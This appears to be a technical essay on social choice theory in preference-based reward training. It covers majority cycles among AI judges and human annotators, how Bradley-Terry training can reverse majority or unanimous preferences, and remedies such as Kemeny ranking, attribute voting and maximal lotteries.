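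AI judges contradict themselves fairly often when they compare many responses. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each task. Its choices contained a cycle on 64% of the programming tasks and 38% of the mathematics tasks. The share of triples that cycle is lower, because ten responses contain 120 triples and a task counts if any one of them cycles.

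*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports the number of cyclic triples instead. An AI judge called JEV compared every pair among 80 texts, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) formed cycles. A judge choosing at random would average 25%. A random selection of ten of these texts would still contain 0.93 cyclic triples on average, so a judge can be consistent on more than 99% of triples and contradict itself in many sets of ten.

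Most of these contradictions probably involve responses of similar quality. Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and three responses have rewards one unit apart, so that each beats the next 73% of the time. The judge's choices then form a cycle about 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% if the rewards are three units apart. JEV's behaviour fits this pattern. Swapping the order of the two texts changed the winner 37% of the time when JEV gave its own choice a probability below 50%, but almost never when the probability was above 95%. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), reviewing earlier research, finds that inconsistency is common among AI judges and worse among weaker ones.

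Noise may be only part of the explanation. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a mixture of several consistent rankings predicts an AI model's choices better than a single ranking does. A judge with several rankings may use a different one for each answer. If the developer asks about each pair once, two rankings are enough to produce a cycle. If the developer asks about each pair many times and takes the more frequent answer, a cycle requires at least three rankings, as it does in a group of annotators.

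### Majority cycles in votes and elections

The closest evidence about majority cycles among model responses comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beats every other selected model in these votes, so it is a Condorcet winner.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found that the votes nevertheless contain a cyclic component too large to be sampling noise. The Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds around every loop of models to add up to zero, and around some loops they don't. The majorities can still form a ranking when this happens. In one of Xing's theoretical examples, the log-odds can be 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. The majorities are then 60%, 60% and 88%, which rank A first, B second and C third,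 but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 2.0. Xing attributes this to people noticing some differences more easily than others, in this case the one between B and C.

Chatbot Arena also pools votes from different people on different prompts. Suppose everyone ranks three models ABC on programming, BCA on poetry and CAB on medical questions, and each topic gets a third of the votes. The pooled majority cycles even though nobody disagrees about any prompt. Pooling can also hide cycles that occur on individual prompts. So neither finding shows how often annotators' majorities cycle among responses to the same prompt.

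Elections provide much better data. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties, and checked whether a majority cycle left the election without a Condorcet winner. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had such a cycle, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

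They then drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the samples produced a cycle. Cycles below a Condorcet winner were also rare and occurred in four elections. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that also suggest cycles are rare in real elections.

Barbaro and Kurella think voters' rankings are far from random because a few political conflicts, or perhaps only one, shape most voters' preferences. Annotators may have less in common. Voters in many countries can place parties on a left-right scale, but no such scale fits both responses to a programming question and responses to a request for a poem. The surveys averaged about 1,730 people per election, while the datasets of model responses have roughly three to ten annotators per prompt.

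The results are less reassuring for smaller votes. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and finds a Condorcet winner in 74% of them. The other 26% may include ties as well as cycles, so the share with a cycle at the top could be much lower.

*Game Arena* (2026) compares eight AI models that played the social deduction game Werewolf, with one model beating another when it won more of their games. Samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average, but the full set of more than 31,000 contained none. These are game wins rather than annotators' votes, but they show why a developer should not conclude much from a cycle in a few comparisons.

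### Tests for the structure itself

No published study appears to have tested whether annotators' rankings of model responses form a median graph, or even whether they pass the test on triples. The closest study is by Gordienko and colleagues, who treat performance metrics as the voters and language models as the options. They test whether the rankings are single-peaked and whether they are group-separable. Rankings are group-separable if every set of two or more options can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one group entirely above the other, in either order. The earlier rankings of a refusal and two answers have this property. Either condition guarantees a majority ranking when the number of voters is odd.

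The main data cover up to 23 language models on 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Across many choices of models and metrics, the majority relation was consistent in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Some of the failures may be ties, since 16 of the 42 sets contained an even number of metrics. With exactly three metrics, where every failure is a cycle, the results depended heavily on which three the researchers chose.

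| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three measure accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two measure accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One measures accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the correct one, so the first row is expected. In the second row, the two accuracy metrics usually agree and outvote the third. The last row combines accuracy, speed and length, and the majority cycles in 19% of cases. Majorities of annotators would probably cycle less often, because most people care about several qualities to some degree, while each metric measures only one. The pattern still supports the idea that cycles come mostly from mixing several qualities rather than from differences over a single one.

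The researchers also tested OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 of the 80 datasets met any of their conditions for guaranteeing a consistent verdict, yet 40 had a consistent majority ranking, and another 21 had a Condorcet winner but no consistent ranking. If annotators' rankings resemble these, a developer who trusted the majority only when one of the conditions held would reject many prompts on which the majority is consistent.

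## Training a reward model that keeps the majority's ranking

Even when annotators have a consistent majority ranking, standard reward training may produce a different one. The Bradley-Terry loss favors responses that win many individual comparisons, so a response that wins one vote by a large margin can score higher than one that wins every vote narrowly. Training on one majority verdict per pair corrects this if the reward model can represent the majority ranking, which a median graph of rankings does not guarantee.

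### Narrow wins and large wins

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose between the answers red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two rank them RGB and three rank them BRG.

| Pair | Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B or R | 3–2 | B beats R |
| B or G | 3–2 | B beats G |
| R or G | 5–0 | R beats G |

The majority ranking is BRG, which three of the five people hold. But R wins the most comparisons, with 7 to B's 6 and G's 2, because it beats G 5–0 and loses to B by only 3–2.

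Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by these totals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study feedback with "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a choice but is missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that training on such data orders responses by Borda count when the data cover all pairs evenly and the reward model can give each response any number.

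The reason is visible in the equations for the best fit. Suppose n annotators each judge every pair, and n(x, y) of them prefer x to y. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x) to zero gives

Σ n σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ n(x, y),

where both sums run over all the other responses y. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for x, and the right-hand side is the number x actually has. If x has a higher reward than z, the model predicts more wins for x against every third response, and also more wins for x than for z when the two meet. A higher reward therefore always goes with more wins.

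In the colour example, the best fit gives G a reward of 0, B about 1.24 and R about 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer R to B, although only 40% do.

These preferences contain only two rankings, which can never produce a majority cycle, and their ranking graph is a median graph with a single edge. The rankings are also single-crossing, and single-peaked on the line B, R, G. All the guarantees of a consistent majority hold, but training still reverses the majority's verdict between the top two responses.

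The reversal depends on G, which nobody ranks first. If the model had produced only R and B, the reward for B would have been 0.41 higher than the reward for R, but with G included it is 0.31 lower. B would also have the highest reward if annotators compared it with R more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

The rewards can't rank a Condorcet winner last, because it wins more than half of its comparisons and so has an above-average number of wins. If everyone prefers x to y, x also gets a higher reward than y, because it does at least as well as y against each of the other responses and wins all the votes between the two.

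Some developers may prefer this outcome. Nobody puts R last, while two of the five people put B last, so R is a reasonable compromise. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, however, find it counterintuitive that the trained model would favour R over most people's first choice. Developers who agree with them need a different training target. Those who prefer the Borda ranking have less reason to look for a median graph, because win totals never form a cycle.

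### One verdict per pair

The simplest correction is to replace the votes on each pair with a single label that records the majority's verdict. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward training then implements the Copeland rule, which scores a response by the number of other responses it beats. In the colour example, B beats two responses, R beats one and G beats none, so the rewards follow the majority ranking. The same happens with any number of responses when the majority relation is a ranking, because the top response beats all the others, the second beats all but one, and so on.

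When the labels form a ranking, the loss has no minimum, because spreading the rewards further apart always lowers it. A penalty on the squared rewards keeps them finite without changing their order. However, the rewards do not show how strong each preference is, because a 3–2 verdict and a 5–0 verdict produce the same label.

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why standard training works as well as it does. Developers usually collect at most one label for each pair, so every pair already has a single verdict. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, standard training gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and reproduces the majority ranking if there is one.

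The "majority" in this result is the one person who judged the pair, and that person may disagree with most annotators or most of the wider population. Suppose a different person judges each pair of colours, chosen at random from a population that divides like the five people above. R always beats G, but B beats each of them only 60% of the time.

| Labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
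| B beats R, B beats G | 36% | B |
| B beats R, G beats B | 24% | three-way tie |
| R beats B | 40% | R |

Whenever the labels are consistent, the trained reward model agrees with all of them, yet R comes first more often than B. This doesn't contradict the result, which is about agreement with the collected labels. Labeling each pair by the majority vote of five people raises the chance that B comes first to about 47%, and using 101 people raises it to about 96%.

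Using one label per pair may not prevent the Borda count from returning either, because a reward model is a single network trained on many prompts. If thousands of users ask the same question in slightly different words, and the model treats the corresponding answers alike, their single labels add up to pooled votes. In the colour example, these would again be about 60% for B over R, 60% for B over G and 100% for R over G, and the order would be R, B, G.

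### Reward models that cannot express every ranking

So far the reward model could give any number to any response. In practice, it has to score responses it has never seen, so the reward must depend on features of the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, analyse the simplest case. Each response has a fixed list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

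r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Training chooses the weights θ. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum, with weights specific to that annotator.

This limits which rankings the reward model can produce. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example with three responses whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest and a negative weight from lowest to highest, so the other four rankings are impossible.

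The majority ranking can be one of the impossible rankings even when every annotator's ranking is possible. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features, which could stand for accuracy, warmth and brevity. One all-round response scores 1/4 on each feature, and six specialist responses each score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the other two. Each of three annotators puts nearly all the weight on a different feature, with small positive weights on the rest, and so ranks one specialist first and the all-round response second.

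The all-round response beats every specialist by at least 2–1, and with the small weights Ge and colleagues choose, the majority relation is a full ranking. No weighted sum can reproduce this ranking, because some specialist always gets at least as much reward as the all-round response. The all-round response gets a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the size of the largest weight. One of the two specialists in the feature with that weight gets its full size.

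The reward model fails here even though the rankings form a median graph. The graph is a star, with the majority ranking at the centre as the median of the three annotators' rankings. Majority preferences cannot cycle, however many people hold each ranking, but the reward model cannot represent the majority ranking.

This problem does not arise when the rankings lie on a path. Puppe and Slinko showed that every odd-sized group on a path or on a suitable square includes someone who holds the majority ranking. So if a weighted sum reproduces each annotator's ranking, it can also reproduce the majority's. Single-crossing preferences are therefore safer for reward training than median graphs in general.

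### When training overrules everyone

Even if a weighted sum could produce the majority ranking, training may not find that sum. Ge and colleagues test reward training against two requirements. Majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority ranking whenever a weighted sum can produce it. Unanimity requires x to have a higher reward than y whenever every annotator prefers x to y.

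Let ℓ(z) be the loss on one comparison, where z is the reward of the rejected response minus the reward of the chosen one. Their theorem covers every convex ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either nondecreasing or strictly convex. Training with any of these losses, which include the common Bradley-Terry and hinge losses, fails both requirements for some annotators and responses. Collecting complete rankings from every annotator doesn't prevent this, nor does comparing all pairs equally often.

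The proof uses three responses and a slightly altered copy of each. The version below has three annotators and two features, detail and clarity, and ε is a very small positive number.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Annotators 1 and 2 (weights 1 and 3) | Annotator 3 (weights −1 and 0) | Trained reward (weights 0.47 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
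| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −ε | ε/2 | ε/2 | ε | −0.47ε |

The other two copies, a′ and b′, have slightly less detail than a and b. Without the copies, two annotators rank the responses abc and one ranks them cba, so every pair splits 2–1. The rewards that best fit these votes drop by about 0.47 from a to b and again from b to c. Response a has one more unit of detail than b, so detail gets a weight of about 0.47. Response b has one more unit each of detail and clarity than c, but the reward gap is the same, so clarity gets a weight of zero.

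The copies barely change this calculation if they are close enough to the originals. Response c′ has a little less detail than c and a little more clarity. All three annotators rank c′ above c, the first two because they value clarity and the third because c′ has less detail. But the trained model puts no weight on clarity and positive weight on detail, so it gives c the higher reward. It also fails to reproduce the majority ranking, although the first two annotators' own weights would produce it.

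(Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof uses an incorrect weight vector. Its weights of 1 and 1 for the larger group would put c above c′. A large enough weight on clarity, such as the 3 used here, repairs the proof.)

Only two rankings occur in this example, so there is again a median structure. But the reversal is worse than in the colour example because it overrules a unanimous preference, which a reward model that could give any number to any response would never do. The failure comes from combining the Bradley-Terry loss with a limited set of possible rewards.

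In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, so disputed pairs keep the weights small. Within that limit, comparisons between very different responses influence the weights more than comparisons between near-copies. They show that a similar reversal can occur with only one annotator if the developer fixes the overall size of the weights.

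### What majority labels repair

Ge and colleagues also consider training a weighted sum on majority labels. If some weights produce the majority ranking, multiplying them by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the loss on that pair is at least ℓ(0). Training therefore finds the majority ranking whenever a weighted sum can express it.

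Unanimity holds in that case too, since a unanimous preference is also a majority preference. But if no weighted sum can express the majority's verdicts, training on majority labels may produce a reward model that contradicts a preference everyone shares. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that outputs a weighted sum and uses only the majority relation sometimes violates unanimity.

Their proof resembles the example of the all-round response. It has nine responses and five annotators, and one response, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others but cannot come first under any weights. Some other response must therefore get a higher reward. For each response that could, they construct five rankings that fit the same majority relation but in which everyone prefers the Condorcet winner to that response. Majority labels are the same for a 3–2 verdict and a 5–0 verdict, so no rule that uses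 only these labels can always avoid giving a response a higher reward than one that everyone prefers to it.

Xiao and colleagues do not face this problem, because they let the reward model give each response any number. The two papers are compatible because majority labels are enough for an unrestricted reward model, while a weighted sum also requires information about which preferences are unanimous.

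Ge and colleagues propose a rule that uses both kinds of information, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. (Pareto optimality is their term for unanimity.) It fills the ranking from the top:

1. Count how many other responses each response beats.
2. Find the response with the highest count that some weights can put first without violating a unanimous preference, and fix it in first place.
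3. Find the response with the highest count that can come second given that choice, and continue until the ranking is complete.

Each check determines whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which a computer can do quickly, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule satisfies both requirements. It also puts a response first whenever more than half of the annotators do, and a winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

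For the seven responses with three features, the rule cannot put the all-round response first. It puts the specialist with the next-highest count first and the all-round response second, and the resulting ranking matches that of one of the three annotators. This favors the annotators who also rank the other specialists low, which is a drawback of using a weighted sum.

Another weakness of the rule is that it can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators but a different one when the groups are combined. It also requires the developer to know the majority verdict and any unanimous preference for every pair, although Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples.

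Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators' rankings come from weighted sums. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum itself for each comparison it gets wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the resulting weighted sum had 16.12% fewer violations than one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

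### Larger models and more even data

Real reward models are much more flexible than weighted sums, so Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether more complex rewards help when the annotators' preferences remain linear. They prove that both majority consistency and unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on its parameters.

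The polynomial proof again has two groups of annotators, who disagree about every pair except one pair of near-copies. The other responses are positioned so that exactly one polynomial best fits the votes on the disputed pairs, and it ranks the near-copies in the opposite order to the one both groups chose. For degree d the example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model can handle any particular example, but it will fail on a larger one. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers of fixed size.

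These proofs do not show how often such arrangements occur in real training data. Unanimous preferences are also rare when many people vote. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply their results mainly to methods such as Constitutional AI, treating each written principle as a voter. With only three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better than another on all of them.

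Changing the data works better than enlarging the model. A comparison of x with y corresponds to an arrow from y to x in the space of features. Its direction determines which annotators prefer x, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training a weighted sum respects unanimity if the arrows all have the same length and cover all directions evenly, and at least two annotators differ. If the lengths vary, covering all directions evenly is not enough.

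A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each comparison before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones.

Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions. Suppose two-thirds of annotators have one set of weights and one-third have another. The larger group decides the majority verdict on every pair, so a majority-consistent reward model must reproduce that group's ranking. Training instead produces weights between the two sets, and the model ranks some pairs as the smaller group does, against the majority.

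Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Under majority consistency, the reward would have to jump from one group's weights to the other's when the larger group's share falls from 51% to 49%, and a developer may prefer a gradual change. This is an objection to the majority ranking as a goal, and it is strongest when the annotators form two groups of nearly equal size.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, credit Hollender and Kraiczy with showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both requirements. But the November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper recovers only unanimity, and only under the conditions above.

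### Merging responses and telling them apart

Features also determine which responses a reward model can tell apart, because two responses with the same features must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues show that this divides the harm from imperfect rewards into two parts. They start from the excess loss, which is a reward model's loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve, including models that predict each pair separately without using rewards.

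For a pair of responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first, p̃ the average share over all pairs with the same features, and q the share that the rewards predict. Write D(p, q) for the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The excess loss is then exactly the average of D(p, p̃) plus the average of D(p̃, q). The first term, called the embedding loss, is the information lost when the features merge different responses. The second, called the agreement cost, arises because no set of rewards fits the remaining preferences.

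Their example has three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). As in the ibuprofen profile, the pooled preferences form a cycle in which two-thirds majorities prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

A reward model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, so p̃ = p and the embedding loss is zero. As in the ibuprofen profile, the best rewards are equal, so the model predicts one half for every pair. The loss for each pair is D(2/3, 1/2), or about 0.057, and all of it is agreement cost.

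Now suppose the model uses only the first feature. The first and third responses both have the value 1, so the model treats them as one. One beats the second response two to one and the other loses to it two to one, so the average preference is one half. Equal rewards fit the averaged preferences perfectly, which makes the agreement cost zero. The total loss per pair is still 0.057, but all of it is now embedding loss.

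| Features used | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| first only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |

The model's features no longer show the majority cycle, but the annotators still disagree and the rewards fit their judgments no better. A low agreement cost can therefore mean either that the annotators have a consistent majority or that the features are too crude to show that the majority is inconsistent.

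Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot answers). They represented the items with two pretrained sentence encoders, programs that turn text into lists of numbers, and varied how many dimensions the reward model could use. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

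They conclude that the richest representation is not always the best, but the split alone doesn't explain why the total would rise. If adding features only separates responses that the model previously merged, the model can ignore the new distinctions and keep its old rewards. So with exact preference shares and no restriction on how features become rewards, the lowest possible total can't increase. A rise must have another cause, such as limits on the rewards, too little data or imperfect training. Dong and colleagues do show that training the representation and the rewards together is not guaranteed to find the best balance.

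### A cycle or only a poor fit

Preferences can have a consistent majority without fitting the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Xing's example, so a positive agreement cost does not mean that the majority cycles. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preferences: those that no reward can order, those that a reward can order but whose shares do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and those that a reward can order and whose shares do fit it.

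For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses abc and 40% rank them cba. The majority ranking is abc, and 60% of annotators support each pairwise verdict. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these shares, because if 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, it predicts that about 69% prefer a to c. The best fit predicts 57%, 57% and 63%, which is slightly wrong on every pair but keeps the majority's order.

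The colour example also has a consistent majority and a poor fit, but there the reward model changes the majority's ranking. The table below compares these cases with a population that fits the model exactly and with the ibuprofen profile. The reward model can give each response its own reward, so all of the excess loss is agreement cost.

| Preferences | Majority cycle? | Excess loss per pair | Order of the trained rewards |
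|---|---|---|---|
| Luce model with weights 3, 2 and 1 | no | 0 | same as the majority's |
| 60% abc, 40% cba | no | 0.002 | same as the majority's |
| 40% RGB, 60% BRG | no | 0.111 | R and B reversed |
| One-third each ABC, BCA and CAB | yes | 0.057 | three-way tie |

The colour example has no majority cycle, but its excess loss is about twice that of the ibuprofen profile. Most of that excess comes from the unanimous preference for R over G, which the model predicts at only 82%. A developer who used the loss to look for cycles would wrongly suspect the colour prompt.

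To measure cycles alone, Dong and colleagues count triples in which each response beats the next by more than a chosen margin. They prove that such triples force the agreement cost above a certain level. The cost can also be high without such triples, as the colour example shows, so its rise on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench could reflect majority cycles, preference strengths that do not fit the formula, or both. To tell these apart, a developer has to look at the majority verdicts directly. Comparing those verdicts with the order of the trained rewards also shows whether training has reversed any of them.

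## What to do when the majority cycles

When the majority cycles, no ranking agrees with every majority verdict. A developer can overrule some of the verdicts, let the model choose at random among several responses, or stop looking for one response that suits everyone. These approaches give different results even for the same three annotators, and each has a drawback.

In the earlier square of responses, a and b are short, c and d are long, and only b and d contain a caveat. The annotators rank them abcd, bdac and cdab. All six pairwise verdicts are 2–1, and five of them follow the order abcd. The exception is that d beats a, so there is no Condorcet winner.

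| Method | Result on the square |
|---|---|
| Voting on each attribute | a |
| Kemeny ranking | abcd |
| Borda count | a and b tie for first place, c and d for third |
| Maximal lottery | a, b or d, with a chance of one third each |
| Stackelberg learning | any of the four, then a response that beats it |

### Voting on each attribute

In this method, the developer looks only at the annotators' favourites and takes a separate majority vote on each attribute. The favourites here are a, b and c. Two are short and two have no caveat, so the result is a, the median.

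Such votes can contradict each other. In the ibuprofen profile, each response is one annotator's favourite. If the annotators vote separately on whether to reject each response, they reject A, B and C by 2–1 each, leaving no response. *The structure of strategy-proof social choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) proves that majority votes on attributes always lead to a response exactly when the responses form a median graph.

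Any two majorities share an annotator, whose favourite has both winning values, so each pair of winning values occurs together in some response. In a median graph, this ensures that a single response has all of them, but in other sets it may not. If the model has produced only 001, 111 and 010 from the earlier cube, and each is one annotator's favourite, their median, 011, is missing, so no available response has all the winning values.

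If preferences are single-peaked on the graph, no annotator can get a better result by reporting a false favourite. Suppose an annotator's true favourite is f and honest reports lead to m. A false report can only move their vote away from f's value on some attributes. The new result may therefore differ from f on attributes where m matched it, but it can't match f where m didn't. So m lies between f and the new result, and the annotator prefers m.

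For example, the third annotator on the square (cdab) prefers d to a and might claim that d is their favourite. The reported favourites would then be a, b and d, and the majorities would choose b (short, with a caveat), which this annotator ranks last.

Few rules have this property. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem says that if annotators can hold any ranking and at least three responses can win, only a dictatorship is immune to false answers. Nehring and Puppe show what becomes possible when preferences are single-peaked. If every response can win, the immune rules are exactly those that vote on each attribute and never produce a contradiction, though some of them use thresholds other than a simple majority. This result requires the permitted rankings to be varied enough in two ways:

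- For any two neighbouring responses x and y, some permitted ranking puts x first and y second.
- If y is not between x and z, some permitted ranking puts x first and z above y.

These conditions matter only for the claim that no other rules are immune. Attribute voting on a median graph remains immune even if annotators hold only some of the single-peaked rankings.

The developer must also fix the graph before collecting answers. Otherwise, as Elkind and colleagues point out for responses on a line, annotators could change the line itself by giving false rankings. The protection also doesn't extend to groups. The second and third annotators both prefer d to a, and if both report d as their favourite, d wins.

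The main drawback on the square is that two of the three annotators prefer d to a. But a beats every annotator's favourite, and Nehring and Puppe show that the median always does when there are three annotators. Here a loses only to d, which no annotator ranks first.

With three independent attributes, the result can be worse. Suppose one annotator wants a source and a warning, another wants a source and a list, and the third wants a warning and a list. Each addition has a 2–1 majority, so the method picks the response with all three. Yet every annotator may find that response cluttered and prefer one with no additions, even if their preferences are single-peaked.

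Nehring and Puppe prove in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* that on a median graph with at most two dimensions, such as the square, attribute voting never picks a response when everyone prefers another one. On a two-dimensional grid with an odd number of annotators, it is the only rule with this property that also treats annotators equally and never lets an annotator gain by answering falsely.

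### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

Attribute voting returns a single response and uses only the annotators' favourites. A developer who wants a full ranking can use the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest disagreements with the annotators. Each pair of responses that an annotator orders differently than the ranking does counts as one disagreement.

The ranking abcd matches the first annotator's ranking on every pair. It differs from the second annotator's on three pairs (a and b, a and d, and c and d) and from the third's on the four pairs that contain one short and one long response, for a total of 7 disagreements.

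Every other ranking has more disagreements. Following a 2–1 verdict creates one disagreement and reversing it creates two, so a ranking that followed all six verdicts would have 6. No ranking can follow all six, because the verdicts contain two cycles of three responses, a–b–d and a–c–d. The only verdict the cycles share is d's win over a, so reversing that verdict is the only way to break both cycles with just one extra disagreement.

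When the majority relation is a ranking, the Kemeny ranking is identical to it, so the two differ only when the majority relation has a cycle. The Kemeny ranking also gives a reward model a consistent order to learn.

The choice can be close, though. The rankings dabc and bcda have 8 disagreements each, only one more than abcd, but dabc puts d first and bcda puts a last. Annotators can also influence the result by giving false answers. If the second annotator moves a from third place to last, reporting bdca instead of bdac, then c beats a and the Kemeny ranking becomes bcda, which puts this annotator's favourite, b, first. The false report doesn't affect attribute voting, because the annotator's favourite stays the same.

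The Borda count is easier to compute. Across the three annotators, a and b win 5 comparisons each, and c and d win 4 each. Standard reward training on all these comparisons gives a and b the same reward, about 0.34 higher than that for c and d. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect chance differences in training to break such ties, so the model would favour a or b arbitrarily.

The Borda result also depends on responses that are not in contention. If the developer drops c, then a, b and d tie with 3 wins each. If the developer drops d instead, a comes first with 4 wins, ahead of b with 3 and c with 2.

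### Deleting comparisons until no cycle remains

Some methods remove cycles from the comparisons before ranking the responses. In GED, Hu and colleagues' method, several AI judges compare the responses. An arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser, with a weight equal to the margin. GED then deletes arrows with the smallest total weight needed to remove every cycle. Finally, it ranks the responses by how many others each can reach along the remaining arrows.

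On the square, all the margins are equal, so the method deletes the arrow from d to a. Response a then reaches three others, b two, c one and d none, so the ranking is again abcd. The ranking is the same because one that reverses the smallest total margin also has the fewest disagreements. Finding the smallest deletion is NP-complete in general, so Hu and colleagues use an approximation.

The justification for deletion depends on two assumptions: the responses have a true order, and each judge independently misorders each pair with a probability below one half. The chance of recovering the true order then approaches 1 as the number of judges grows.

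Their experiments mostly fit this assumption. The language model Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, most of which test tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Three smaller models compared the answers, and GED chose one. The average score was 56.05 with deletion and 54.87 without it. In a second test, AI judges ranked 30 language models. Deletion raised the correlation between their ranking and the benchmark's own from 0.707 to 0.725.

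Hu and colleagues also used the method to choose training data for Llama-2-7B, which averaged 67.17, compared with 66.14 when they chose responses at random. They didn't train a version on data chosen without deletion, so this test doesn't show how much deletion contributed.

Two of the three annotators on the square prefer d to a. Neither has made a mistake, so deleting their verdict treats a majority preference as noise. Deletion makes more sense when a cycle disappears as more judges answer, or when the judges are trying to find a correct answer.

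A developer can also remove a cycle unintentionally by not collecting every comparison. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) make this point in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* about a cycle like the one in the ibuprofen profile. With only comparisons of A with B and B with C, reward training puts A first. If the comparisons of A with B are missing, B comes first, and if those of B with C are missing, C comes first. The data then look consistent, but the winner depends on which pair the developer left out.

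### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability so that no response beats the lottery on average. On the square, it picks a, b or d with probability one third each. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each of these three to each possible challenger, counting a response as one half against itself.

| Challenger | If the lottery picks a | If it picks b | If it picks d | Average |
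|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| b | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| d | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any fixed choice would lose to some challenger by 2–1, but the lottery gets at least half the votes on average against any challenger. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that linear programming finds such a lottery in polynomial time. Unlike the Borda count, the lottery doesn't change if the developer drops c.

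Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a language model towards such a lottery. Instead of a reward model, the developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The language model then learns a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible response, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

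max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses choose each with equal probability.

Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, this solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise it randomizes over at least three responses. Their result does not account for the penalty that developers usually add to keep the trained model close to the original one.

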